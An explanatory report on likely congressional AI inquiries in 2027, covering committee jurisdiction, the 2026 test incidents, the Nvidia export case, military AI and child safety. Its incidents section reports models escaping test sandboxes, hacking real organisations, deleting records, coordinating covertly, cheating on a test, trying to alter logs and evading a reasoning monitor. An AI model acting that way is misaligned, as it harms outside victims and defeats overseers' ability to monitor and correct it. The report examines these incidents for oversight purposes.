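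The fight over the select committee on China shows why chairs care how committee work is divided. The House created the temporary committee in 2023, and it later led the drafting of the law against TikTok and took part in the Nvidia inquiry. Meeks and other Democrats want to bring its work under Foreign Affairs, according to Newtalk's *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Meeks argues that his committee is ready to oversee the administration's China policy itself.

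John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the Select Committee on the CCP, wants the committee to continue and said so in a committee statement, *Moolenaar* (2026), within a week of the election. Rush Doshi, a White House official under Joe Biden, and Michael Wessel, a public affairs consultant, also want it to continue. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*, they argue that a select committee can look at all of China policy, while other committees see only the part within their own jurisdiction.

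The same argument would support a select committee on AI, and Meeks' objection would apply to it too. Such a committee could hold one set of hearings instead of five, which would suit companies and might produce better questions, but existing chairs would lose their best-known witnesses to it. Jeffries can probably impose an arrangement on House Democrats if he cares enough, but he has no authority over the Senate.

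Committees can still cooperate without a single panel, as the three House committees did when they shared one interview with Huang. But such arrangements are voluntary and don't bind the other chamber.

Each chair has separate authority, so a company's agreement with one committee about which documents to hand over, or what to keep confidential, doesn't bind another. In the example above, Energy and Commerce might accept a summary of the logs because it mostly wants to know about customers. Blumenthal could still demand the originals, and the company could not cite Pallone's acceptance of the summary as a reason to refuse.

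Congressional inquiries into surveillance pricing have already overlapped. Under Republican control, House Oversight opened an inquiry into the use of AI and personal data to raise prices, while Pallone was running his own from the minority and Hawley was holding his hearing in a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Wiley's account doesn't mention any coordination among the three. From January, Pallone and Garcia will probably both be able to issue subpoenas on the subject.

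## What would committees ask about safety incidents and model testing?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. In these tests, the tester typically gives the model a fictional target and a hidden piece of text to retrieve, and lowers the usual safeguards to see what the model can do. The model is supposed to have no internet connection, but in these cases it reached the internet and attacked real systems.

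Members of both parties wrote to the companies within two weeks of the first disclosure. Many of their questions remain unanswered, and a committee could ask them again in 2027.

### What happened in the tests

| Company | When the break-ins happened | Victims | When the company found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services | 19 to 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
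| Anthropic | January, and from April | Three organisations, plus those in the January case | 24 July, and August for the January case | 30 July and 9 September |
| Meta | Unclear | One unnamed organisation | Unclear | 5 August |
| Google | May | Three companies | End of July | 18 September |

The largest break-in was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. It did not mention that the team's alert came three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. OpenAI gave the date of the alert in a fuller account on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where it also disclosed that an internal team had seen a model reach the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a security problem on 5 July did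 not know that the models had also found a way to pass each other messages. They closed the gaps they knew about, the tests resumed, and within a week the models had broken into Hugging Face.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs for similar cases and found three, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. In August its staff found a fourth case, from January, in records that the first search had missed. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did and wrote) and found nothing else as serious. In July Anthropic had reported that a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a real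 company's data, and in September it added that the model had deleted records.

Google learned of its incidents at about the same time as Anthropic. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google felt the incidents did not require public disclosure. The public heard about them seven weeks later, when The Wall Street Journal reported them and Google confirmed the report. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) notes that the models reportedly took no information. Even so, a committee would want to know who at Google decided against disclosure, and whether a company should be free to make that decision.

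One testing firm, Irregular, connects the four companies. Willison (2026) quotes the Journal as linking it to incidents at all of them, although OpenAI ran the test that led to Hugging Face itself. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for its incident. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and did not involve a "sandbox escape", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). (A sandbox is a sealed environment for running software.)

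OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's and Meta's used a connection that someone had left open by mistake. Because of this difference, which Irregular pointed out, a committee would have to ask OpenAI why its barriers failed and ask the others why nobody had checked that the barriers were there. Press accounts sometimes confuse the incidents. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) attributes the Hugging Face break-in to models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, but both companies' statements attribute it to OpenAI's alone.

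### What members asked, and what they got back

In an early letter on 3 August, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Four days later, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026), a Delaware Democrat, sent Meta 18 questions, including who at Meta can approve a test with reduced safeguards and whether the model could have reached critical infrastructure.

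Greg Casar's three letters followed on 10 August. In the one to Speaker Mike Johnson, 19 members asked for hearings with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, MeriTalk reported. They also raised job losses from AI, so a hearing on the break-ins might cover those too.

Casar (2026) and 28 colleagues sent OpenAI the most detailed letter. The table groups the letter's main questions by subject. The last column draws on OpenAI's August account and Casar's list of what was still missing in September.

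| Subject | What members asked OpenAI | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | When the models got out, when staff noticed, and when they contacted Hugging Face | Most of the dates |
| Warnings | "Did internal or external actors warn the company" of the risk? | A team saw signs in May, but the leaders handling the July response did not know their significance |
| Monitoring | Whether anyone was watching, and whether monitoring had been off in earlier tests | OpenAI's main monitors did not cover this test; nothing on earlier tests |
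| Motive | Why the model attacked Hugging Face, and what instructions and scoring it had | It was trying to cheat on the test; OpenAI has not released the instructions |
| Other incidents | How often models had gone beyond their permissions in the past year | No count |
| Risk rating | How OpenAI had classified the models, and whether the required safeguards were in place | No answer |
| Government | Whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any agency | OpenAI named none |

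Members also asked whether OpenAI had really stopped training new models, because Altman had said in a podcast that it "paused training". Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause covered only some aspects of training. OpenAI later said that it had paused one stage of training for the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

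The letter ends with the question "What does OpenAI still not know about the Hugging Face incident?" This would be a good question for a witness under oath. Claiming to know everything would be risky, given how much the companies' accounts changed between July and September.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, and mostly pointed to material it had already published. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient". He was particularly unhappy with the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Their investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first signs of trouble in May and the models' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The published reports still showed that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) had coordinated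 with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Rep. Greg Casar was no more satisfied with Anthropic's reply. Members had asked about its testing partner's failure to notice the break-ins and about a disclosure that Claude had "tried and failed" to get real money, according to his office's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026). In his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he complained that Anthropic had failed to fully answer most of the questions. His main example was the question of how many times in the past year a model inside the company had acted outside its limits. Anthropic's September search found no other case as serious, which partly addresses the question but doesn't provide a count. Casar gave both companies until 15 September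 to answer in full.

Republicans have made similar demands. In September Josh Hawley asked Altman to provide internal communications and the reasoning behind OpenAI's decisions by 1 October. CyberScoop reported that Hawley, like Casar, complained that the outside investigators had seen too little. If Hawley still wants those documents in January, Senate Democrats may find it easier to get Republican consent for a subpoena on this subject than on most others. In the House, Casar sits on the Oversight Committee and could press its next chair directly.

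### The hearing of 2 December

Congress held one hearing on the incidents before the majority changed, titled "Defend, Detect, Disclose: Responding to AI-Enabled Cyber Incidents". The House Oversight Committee listed two subcommittees for it, on cybersecurity and on economic growth. Johnson reported that Democrats used it to promise investigations and new rules in January.

Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, argued that a company whose models can break into other systems must also secure the systems it tests them on. He said developers cannot excuse gaps in their own security by calling their models "too strong or unpredictable to control". Morgan Plummer, a witness from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted Congress to make companies test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, as several pending bills would require. Plummer also asked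 for mandatory reports of serious incidents and for access for independent testers.

Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, first asked where "existing laws are inadequate", mentioning those against fraud, theft and hacking. He also warned that a new regulation could take two or three years, by which time the technology would probably look entirely different. Neil Chilson, a witness from the Abundance Institute, another nonprofit, argued more fully for relying on existing law. He said people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and set the objectives, so the models had not simply gone rogue, and the law can require those people to take reasonable care. He wanted more action from agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

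Chilson and Frost both hold the developers responsible for what happened, which is more agreement than their parties' positions suggest. They disagree on whether existing law allows anyone to enforce that responsibility.

Burlison's example shows the difficulty. A prosecutor using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, must prove that someone intended to access a computer without authorisation. The engineers who ran the 2026 tests intended their models to hack something, but not a real company, and a prosecutor cannot charge a model. OpenAI's case is somewhat different because some staff knew in May that models were getting onto the internet. But continuing despite a known risk looks more like carelessness than an intention to enter Hugging Face. Chilson's standard of reasonable care fits these facts much better than the hacking law.

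Hawley has suggested amending the act to make developers criminally liable when their AI agents hack someone. This would close the gap, but companies that could be prosecuted for the incidents they find might search for them less thoroughly. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records, and two of the victims did not know anything had happened.

A committee could help settle the argument by finding out what the companies knew before each test. If emails show that managers ignored clear warnings and no existing law covers their conduct, the case for a new law becomes stronger. If the same facts would support a negligence claim or agency action, Chilson has a good point. He also called for more congressional oversight, which the Democrats also want.

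### What could the companies' records prove?

The companies hold most of the records that would answer these questions. Getting them would not settle everything, however.

Pre-release test results show what a company knew about a model's abilities when it put the model on sale, but they are weaker evidence of how the model will behave. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct as serious as the break-ins. The company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a real network with a task that had no permitted solution. When it built one afterwards, Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried it most, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

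Test results also depend on which version of a model the company tested. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. A senator who cites a result from a model without safeguards may therefore be describing something no customer can use. But a company that quotes only the results for the finished product leaves out the version its own staff run. High scores on ordinary tests can also mislead, because the model's training data may have included the questions. Google DeepMind (2026) recently had outsiders test one of its models with questions it could not see, partly to avoid this problem.

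Casar has pressed hardest for the incident logs, which would show what a model did, in what order, and what it took. The logs also include the model's written reasoning, which is easy to take too literally. In July, Anthropic relied on such reasoning when it concluded that its models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. In September, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. After more experiments, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 had explained away considerable evidence that it was on the real internet.

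Neither committee staff nor the companies could read hundreds of millions of transcripts. The companies use AI to search them, and Anthropic's first search missed a case. The investigators at METR and Redwood Research also warned that their AI-assisted analysis might contain errors. According to Casar, they found that some of OpenAI's agents had tried to alter the logs. A committee would probably do better to demand complete records for a few important days than to ask for everything. It might also have to read them in private. Anthropic has published the transcript of one incident, but said in July that it could not yet release others without endangering the victims.

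Records of release decisions would show who approved a model, on what evidence, and whether anyone objected. For example, Casar wrote in his letter that OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that it lacked robust tests of "long-range autonomy", roughly a model's ability to work alone for long periods. That same month, he wrote, the company released a model it had rated high-risk for cybersecurity and omitted certain safeguards on the grounds that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Internal messages might show whether anyone at OpenAI pointed out that it had no robust way to test this.

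A company's published reports are less likely to contain such an exchange, though they can be fairly candid. For example, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview.

However, release records would miss some of the most important decisions, because the model behind most of the activity at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A committee would also need to know who decided to run the test with lowered safeguards and who allowed testing to restart in July.

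Monitoring after release helps show what models do for customers, but it would have revealed little about the break-ins, which happened inside the companies or at their testing partner. A lack of alerts may only mean that nobody was monitoring the models there. OpenAI now says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's new system for blocking dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but another of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Both companies ran these checks on incidents they already knew about, so a sceptical member might ask how the monitors perform on cases that outsiders design.

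### Questions for the government's own testers

The Commerce Department's former US AI Safety Institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026, when it was still the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to Pan's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*. Fortune (2026) reported that the May announcement later disappeared from the department's website.

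WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how the centre's mission has changed as it has been renamed and what evaluations it now carries out. They may also ask whether changes in its leadership and staff have made it less capable or less independent. They could easily start by asking about the missing announcement.

The break-ins raise more specific questions. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions on the real internet during its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given its model internet access. Members could ask whether CAISSI has seen anything similar and, if so, why it did not tell the public. They could also ask whether any of the four developers told CAISSI about their incidents before making them public.

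Committees could also ask whether CAISSI's agreements cover the right models. The agreements provide for testing before public release, so OpenAI's research prototype would probably have fallen outside them. Democrats who want mandatory testing would have to decide whether it should start when a company plans to sell a model or when its staff first run it.

If the administration withholds CAISSI's test results, a committee could ask the developers for any copies that CAISSI sent them.

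## What would they ask about chips, military use and ties to the administration?

Democrats have been more specific about Nvidia than about any company that builds AI models, and they will inherit an inquiry already well advanced. Members want to know how restricted chips reached China and whether Nvidia's closeness to the Trump administration protected it. They have similar questions about companies that sell AI to the Pentagon but have done much less work on them.

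### How the Nvidia inquiry began

Megaspeed, a computing company based in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's AI chips. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed was violating export controls. The Department of Justice (2026) gave an official account of the investigation in a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, US agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is still open. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

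The reason for the handover is disputed. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its own inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the investigators. Commerce officials deny that their superiors interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia, according to 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, a Taiwanese news report. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons have asked the administration to preserve Teter's August 2025 correspondence with Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at Commerce. Their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), also covers a call Teter reportedly made to Kessler. The joint statement gives no date for the handover. If the handover came before August 2025, that correspondence can't have caused it, though earlier contacts might have.

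Congress took up the matter seriously after 29 October 2026, when the Times reported that US officials saw Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as the target of a Chinese spy operation involving Alice Huang. He acknowledged a relationship with her but has testified that he never suspected her of spying. Beijing denies the allegation. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump pressed board* (2026), after he resigned and then offered to return, the board said it had no plans to reinstate him. On 23 November it voted unanimously to reinstate him.

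Nvidia announced that its board had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident on that basis that Huang's return posed no national security risk. Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do", according to the Associated Press' *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* (2026). Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, asked who in the government had given the input, what they had told the board, and why the board had concluded there was no risk.

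Huang has since answered part of the first question. He told senators that Trump called him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). But the basis for the reassurance is still unclear. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, but spies can target people who have done nothing wrong. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, wanted to know whether the FBI had given Huang a defensive briefing, a warning to someone a foreign service may be targeting. Huang testified that the government had never given him a counterintelligence debriefing about the relationship. If so, a committee would want to know how officials had judged the risk.

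### What came of the December questioning

Huang's private interview with House members on 1 December was under oath, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). He did not recall or know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, or why it had stopped the sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists these gaps and adds that he repeatedly named Teter as the person responsible for export compliance and customer checks.

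The Republican majority selected the items on that list, which is less careful than the transcript. The majority asserts, for instance, that Alice Huang had "unmonitored access" to Huang's devices at least once. According to NPR, he conceded only that he believed he had once fallen asleep in a room with her and the devices.

The committees planned to interview Teter the next day. Mollman and Feldman link to an earlier Newsweek report that a House committee chair thought Nvidia's lawyer had "absolutely contradicted" Huang. Huang's transcript is public, but the committees do not appear to have published Teter's. The contradiction could matter more than anything Huang failed to remember if it concerns what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed.

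Huang was the only witness at the Senate hearing on 3 December, which the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America’s AI Advantage* listed as oversight of export controls. He made the clearest concession so far when he told the chair, Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

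Huang did not concede that Nvidia had broken the law. He said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them. In a statement after the hearing, Nvidia said that Huang had made clear its compliance with export control laws and its new safeguards. Huang's wording depends on what the company believed, and a seller can believe its customers are honest because it asked them few questions. US export rules cover this case by defining knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and investigators may infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of the facts. A committee would therefore look for warnings that reached Nvidia before June 2025 and for what its staff did about them. Huang told the House that site visits to Megaspeed had found no evidence of smuggling.

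At the same hearing, Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed authorising a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and the committee agreed by voice vote with no audible objection (Faisal, 2026, *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing*). *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reports that Lutnick had already promised to testify. His plans had changed several times, which may explain why senators wanted a backup. Maria Cantwell has asked for the Banking and Commerce committees to question him jointly (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing*).

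### Will it stay bipartisan?

Republicans have run most of the inquiry so far, and several have been as harsh as any Democrat. The three House chairs who arranged Huang's interview, John Moolenaar, Rick Crawford and Brian Mast, asked in a joint statement for answers on "the mass smuggling of NVIDIA products" and their diversion to the Chinese military. At the Senate hearing, Katie Britt of Alabama called Huang's case for selling older chips to China "totally unacceptable". Pete Ricketts of Nebraska told him "I don't believe a single word that you say" and called for subpoenas to Nvidia's board.

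Some of this support will disappear in January. Cornyn lost his seat after Trump endorsed his opponent in the Republican primary, and Tillis did not seek another term. Republicans who are leaving office have less to fear from the president. But Curtis and Britt have years left in their terms, as does Jim Banks of Indiana, who has worked with Warren on chip exports since before the election.

The parties also differ on whom to blame. The House chairs concentrate on China and Nvidia. Hakeem Jeffries' promised investigation would also cover what he calls "corrupt abuse of power" by Lutnick and his department, and Chuck Schumer's would extend to anyone "selling out our national security for financial gain". Republicans may be more willing to help Warren obtain Nvidia's sales records than the president's phone logs. But a few have gone further, including John Kennedy of Louisiana, who said of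 the Commerce Department's enforcement that "it appears that they knowingly allowed this to happen".

Andy Kim has asked for a classified briefing for senators as well as sworn testimony. Of the three witnesses he named, Huang has testified and Lutnick is due to. The third, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, may be the most interesting one left because he has taken the Democrats' side of the argument, which cabinet secretaries rarely do. He has publicly criticised the Commerce Department for being slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and asked on television whether Nvidia was pressing "seemingly illicit sales" to boost its earnings.

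### What do Democrats want to know about chip sales?

Besides smuggling in restricted chips, a Chinese company can rent time on them in another country's data centres. Kim asked Huang how Nvidia oversees companies that rent out computing power, including to customers with possible links to China's military. Huang answered that these users are "not my customers" and that knowing the end user is "a real problem for the world". If Kim pursues this, he will need records from the companies that own the data centres as well as from Nvidia. Nvidia has developed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help it identify and locate its chips, but Huang said some customers and countries might not accept it.

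The Trump administration has also allowed some sales openly. Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the Senate and House tax committees, announced an investigation of these sales in a letter to Lutnick on 12 November, which the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published. It concerns the H200, an advanced AI chip that Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to China. The letter describes how the arrangement works:

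1. Nvidia's supplier makes the chips in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia sends them to the United States for a security review.
3. The government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive.
4. Commerce grants an export licence, and the chips go on to the Chinese buyer.

Wyden and Neal call this an unconstitutional tax on exports. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, while the law Trump used, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The administration can answer that the tariff falls on an import. The Democrats' best reply is that the chips enter the country only to be re-exported. Committee members can debate this without Nvidia's help, but they would need its records to find out who proposed the arrangement.

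The letter also accuses Commerce of approving buyers with ties to the Chinese government and military, including companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. A White House spokesman told Newsweek that the most advanced chips must go to US companies, "not Chinese shell companies". His statement doesn't settle the argument over the H200, because it is no longer Nvidia's most advanced chip. Wyden and Neal asked Lutnick to preserve the licence applications, his department's communications with Nvidia, and the records of the tariff decision.

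On 2 December Wyden and Warren wrote to Huang himself, this time as "incoming Chairs" (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Their letter is largely about accounting, and they asked for answers by 14 December. For the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia reported its revenue by billing location. Singapore accounted for about $23.6 billion, or 18% of the total, although shipments there were worth less than 2%. Later in 2025 Nvidia began to report revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and Singapore no longer appeared in the table.

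The senators suggest that Nvidia may have wanted to hide the extent of its ties to Megaspeed from investors. The timing is consistent with that, since Nvidia began reporting revenue by customers' headquarters in the quarter after it stopped selling to the company. The change is also consistent with Nvidia's explanation that headquarters give "a better representation" of where its revenue comes from. A billing address is a poor guide to where a chip ends up, and Nvidia had already told investors that customers "almost always" shipped products billed to Singapore elsewhere. But a headquarters address is no better for finding smuggled chips, so the most useful request in the letter is for a breakdown of those sales by product and final country.

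The senators also want to know how much Megaspeed itself bought. Warren and Coons' November letter put the figure at more than $4.8 billion since June 2024, while the December letter put it at nearly $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025. The periods differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Nvidia should be able to give an exact number.

Nvidia has since told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, that its investigation into Huang's actions found "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting. A material weakness means a company's checks might miss a serious error in its accounts, but doesn't prove there is one. Nvidia is delaying its quarterly filings. Senator Ruben Gallego also wants Congress to examine who traded Nvidia shares just before the board reinstated Huang.

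### Military use of AI

Democrats have aimed most of their questions about military AI at the White House and the Pentagon. On 29 October Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the ranking members of House Judiciary and House Oversight, wrote to Trump about his administration's use of chatbots. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that they asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on contracts with AI vendors, security safeguards, record-keeping and past incidents.

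In their letter, Raskin and Garcia cite press reports that Trump spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. He reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. They also mention a US strike on an Iranian elementary school, which killed 123 children, and an incident in which the military prepared to intercept a ship it had misidentified. They say the ship incident could have started a war with China.

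They present both as examples of AI misuse but are more cautious about the cause of the school strike. They write that *if* the military killed the children because of a chatbot's faulty advice, the public has a right to know. A committee would have to establish which system the military used, what it produced, and whether an officer checked the result. The developer might not know, because military systems can run on classified networks where it can't see what users ask.

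Members would also ask what limits apply to military use of AI. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't ban them. Because the directive concerns weapons, it may not cover a chatbot that summarises intelligence for an officer choosing a target. The other limits are in companies' usage policies and contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The contracts that Warren requested in July 2026 could show whether each company accepted the same terms and how officials chose them.

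Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes those terms more important. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from defence work. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

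*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws.

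Either way, a committee can ask questions that the courts did not have to settle. Members might ask why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic, since other developers can also influence their models. They could ask its competitors whether they accepted uses that Anthropic refused, and then decide whether Congress should write limits into law. Anthropic might welcome such a hearing, but it would be less comfortable for a company that had accepted the Pentagon's terms and told the public little about them.

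### Why companies become witnesses

Committees may turn to companies when the administration withholds its records, as the law firms predicted. Donations give committees another reason to question companies. If an official trades a favourable decision for a donation, the official's abuse of public power is more serious than the donor's conduct, but the donor's internal emails may be the best evidence of why it donated.

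Nvidia gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom about a month before the administration decided to allow H200 sales. Wyden and Neal count at least $26 million for the president's "personal priorities". Gregory Meeks raised the timing in the House interview, and Huang testified that the donation and the decision were unrelated. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were all on a list of ballroom donors that the White House released in October 2025, and all four have business that depends on federal decisions.

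Federal bribery law generally requires prosecutors to show a corrupt exchange of something of value for an official act. A donation followed by a favorable decision isn't enough, since companies that want something from the government often donate and sometimes get what they want on the merits. Congress can investigate conduct well short of bribery, but it still needs more than a list of meetings to show impropriety. The table lists what is known about four contacts and what further evidence would suggest that something improper happened.

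| Contact | Known or reported so far | What would suggest wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's ballroom donation | The amount and the timing; Huang denies a link to the H200 decision | A message that ties the donation to the decision |
| Teter's contacts with Commerce | Press reports of a call and correspondence; officials deny interference | An order to drop the Megaspeed inquiry or to tell Nvidia about it |
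| Officials' role in Huang's return | Trump's calls, Vance's offer, and the board's own reference to government "input" | A threat or promise to directors, or an assurance that officials knew was unfounded |
| Musk's access to Trump | Reports of the Grok session; several agencies use or are testing Grok | An official who overrode a security or quality review to help xAI |

Prosecutors draw a similar distinction. They have subpoenaed Nvidia in criminal smuggling cases but are treating it as a witness rather than the focus, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Even so, its executives may spend months answering questions, and a careless answer under oath can create a new legal problem.

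Some of the evidence about Nvidia may already be gone. Huang told the House that he routinely deleted messages and could not recall whether he had deleted those with the president. He said he had spoken to Trump between receiving the House's request and testifying, but that they had not discussed his testimony. The directors who reinstated him may be better witnesses to what the government said in November, and Warren and Ricketts want answers from them.

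## What would they ask about competition, data and harm to consumers?

Inquiries into competition, data and harm to consumers could involve far more companies than the Nvidia affair, because few AI companies sell restricted chips or hold Pentagon contracts, and many more set prices with software, run data centres or let teenagers use a chatbot.

The evidence that inquiries are coming is strongest for harm to consumers, because Frank Pallone already has one open into pricing and will probably chair House Energy and Commerce. Data centre costs are a close second, and could get an earlier hearing because voters care so much about them. Competition is third, because three likely chairs have written letters about AI deals, some of them since 2024, but none appears to have promised a hearing. The evidence is weakest for training data and the privacy of chatbot conversations, where no likely chair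 appears to have announced an inquiry into AI developers.

### Children and chatbots

Parents and members of Congress from both parties accuse AI companies of releasing chatbots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves or drew them into sexual conversations. In September 2025, parents testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about their children's deaths after long conversations with ChatGPT or Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee heard from two psychiatrists and a privacy researcher in November. No AI executive testified at either hearing.

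According to MoFo Tech, these hearings, and letters from senators of both parties, led to bills that would restrict children's access to chatbots and others that would let victims sue developers and deployers in federal court. Both kinds of bill had bipartisan support, but in spring 2026 Morrison Foerster still thought it uncertain whether they would pass.

The companies changed their products faster than lawmakers changed the law. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, and OpenAI introduced parental controls. Both companies were also facing lawsuits from families, so the hearings may have contributed little to these changes.

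Morrison Foerster counted about ten congressional hearings and more than 20 letters on AI and the private sector in the first three months of 2026. Their subjects included chatbots and children, and AI in toys. Holland & Knight, in Mondaq's *Warning Signs*, also found "widespread interest" in investigating chatbots, particularly over child safety.

A committee could start with material the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already requested. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, Snap, xAI, OpenAI and Character Technologies to explain how their chatbots deal with children and teenagers. *Google, Meta, OpenAI, others hit by US FTC investigative demand over chatbots* (Swift and Miller, 2025) reported that the orders also cover how the companies make money from chatbots and share data. The agency issued them under Section 6(b) of its founding law, which lets it study an industry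 without accusing anyone.

A committee would also want the results of tests run on teenagers' accounts, warnings from staff before a launch, and figures on how often conversations turn dangerous. Companies do collect such figures. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. An obvious request would be the same figure for users under 18, from before and after the parental controls were introduced.

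### Prices set by algorithm

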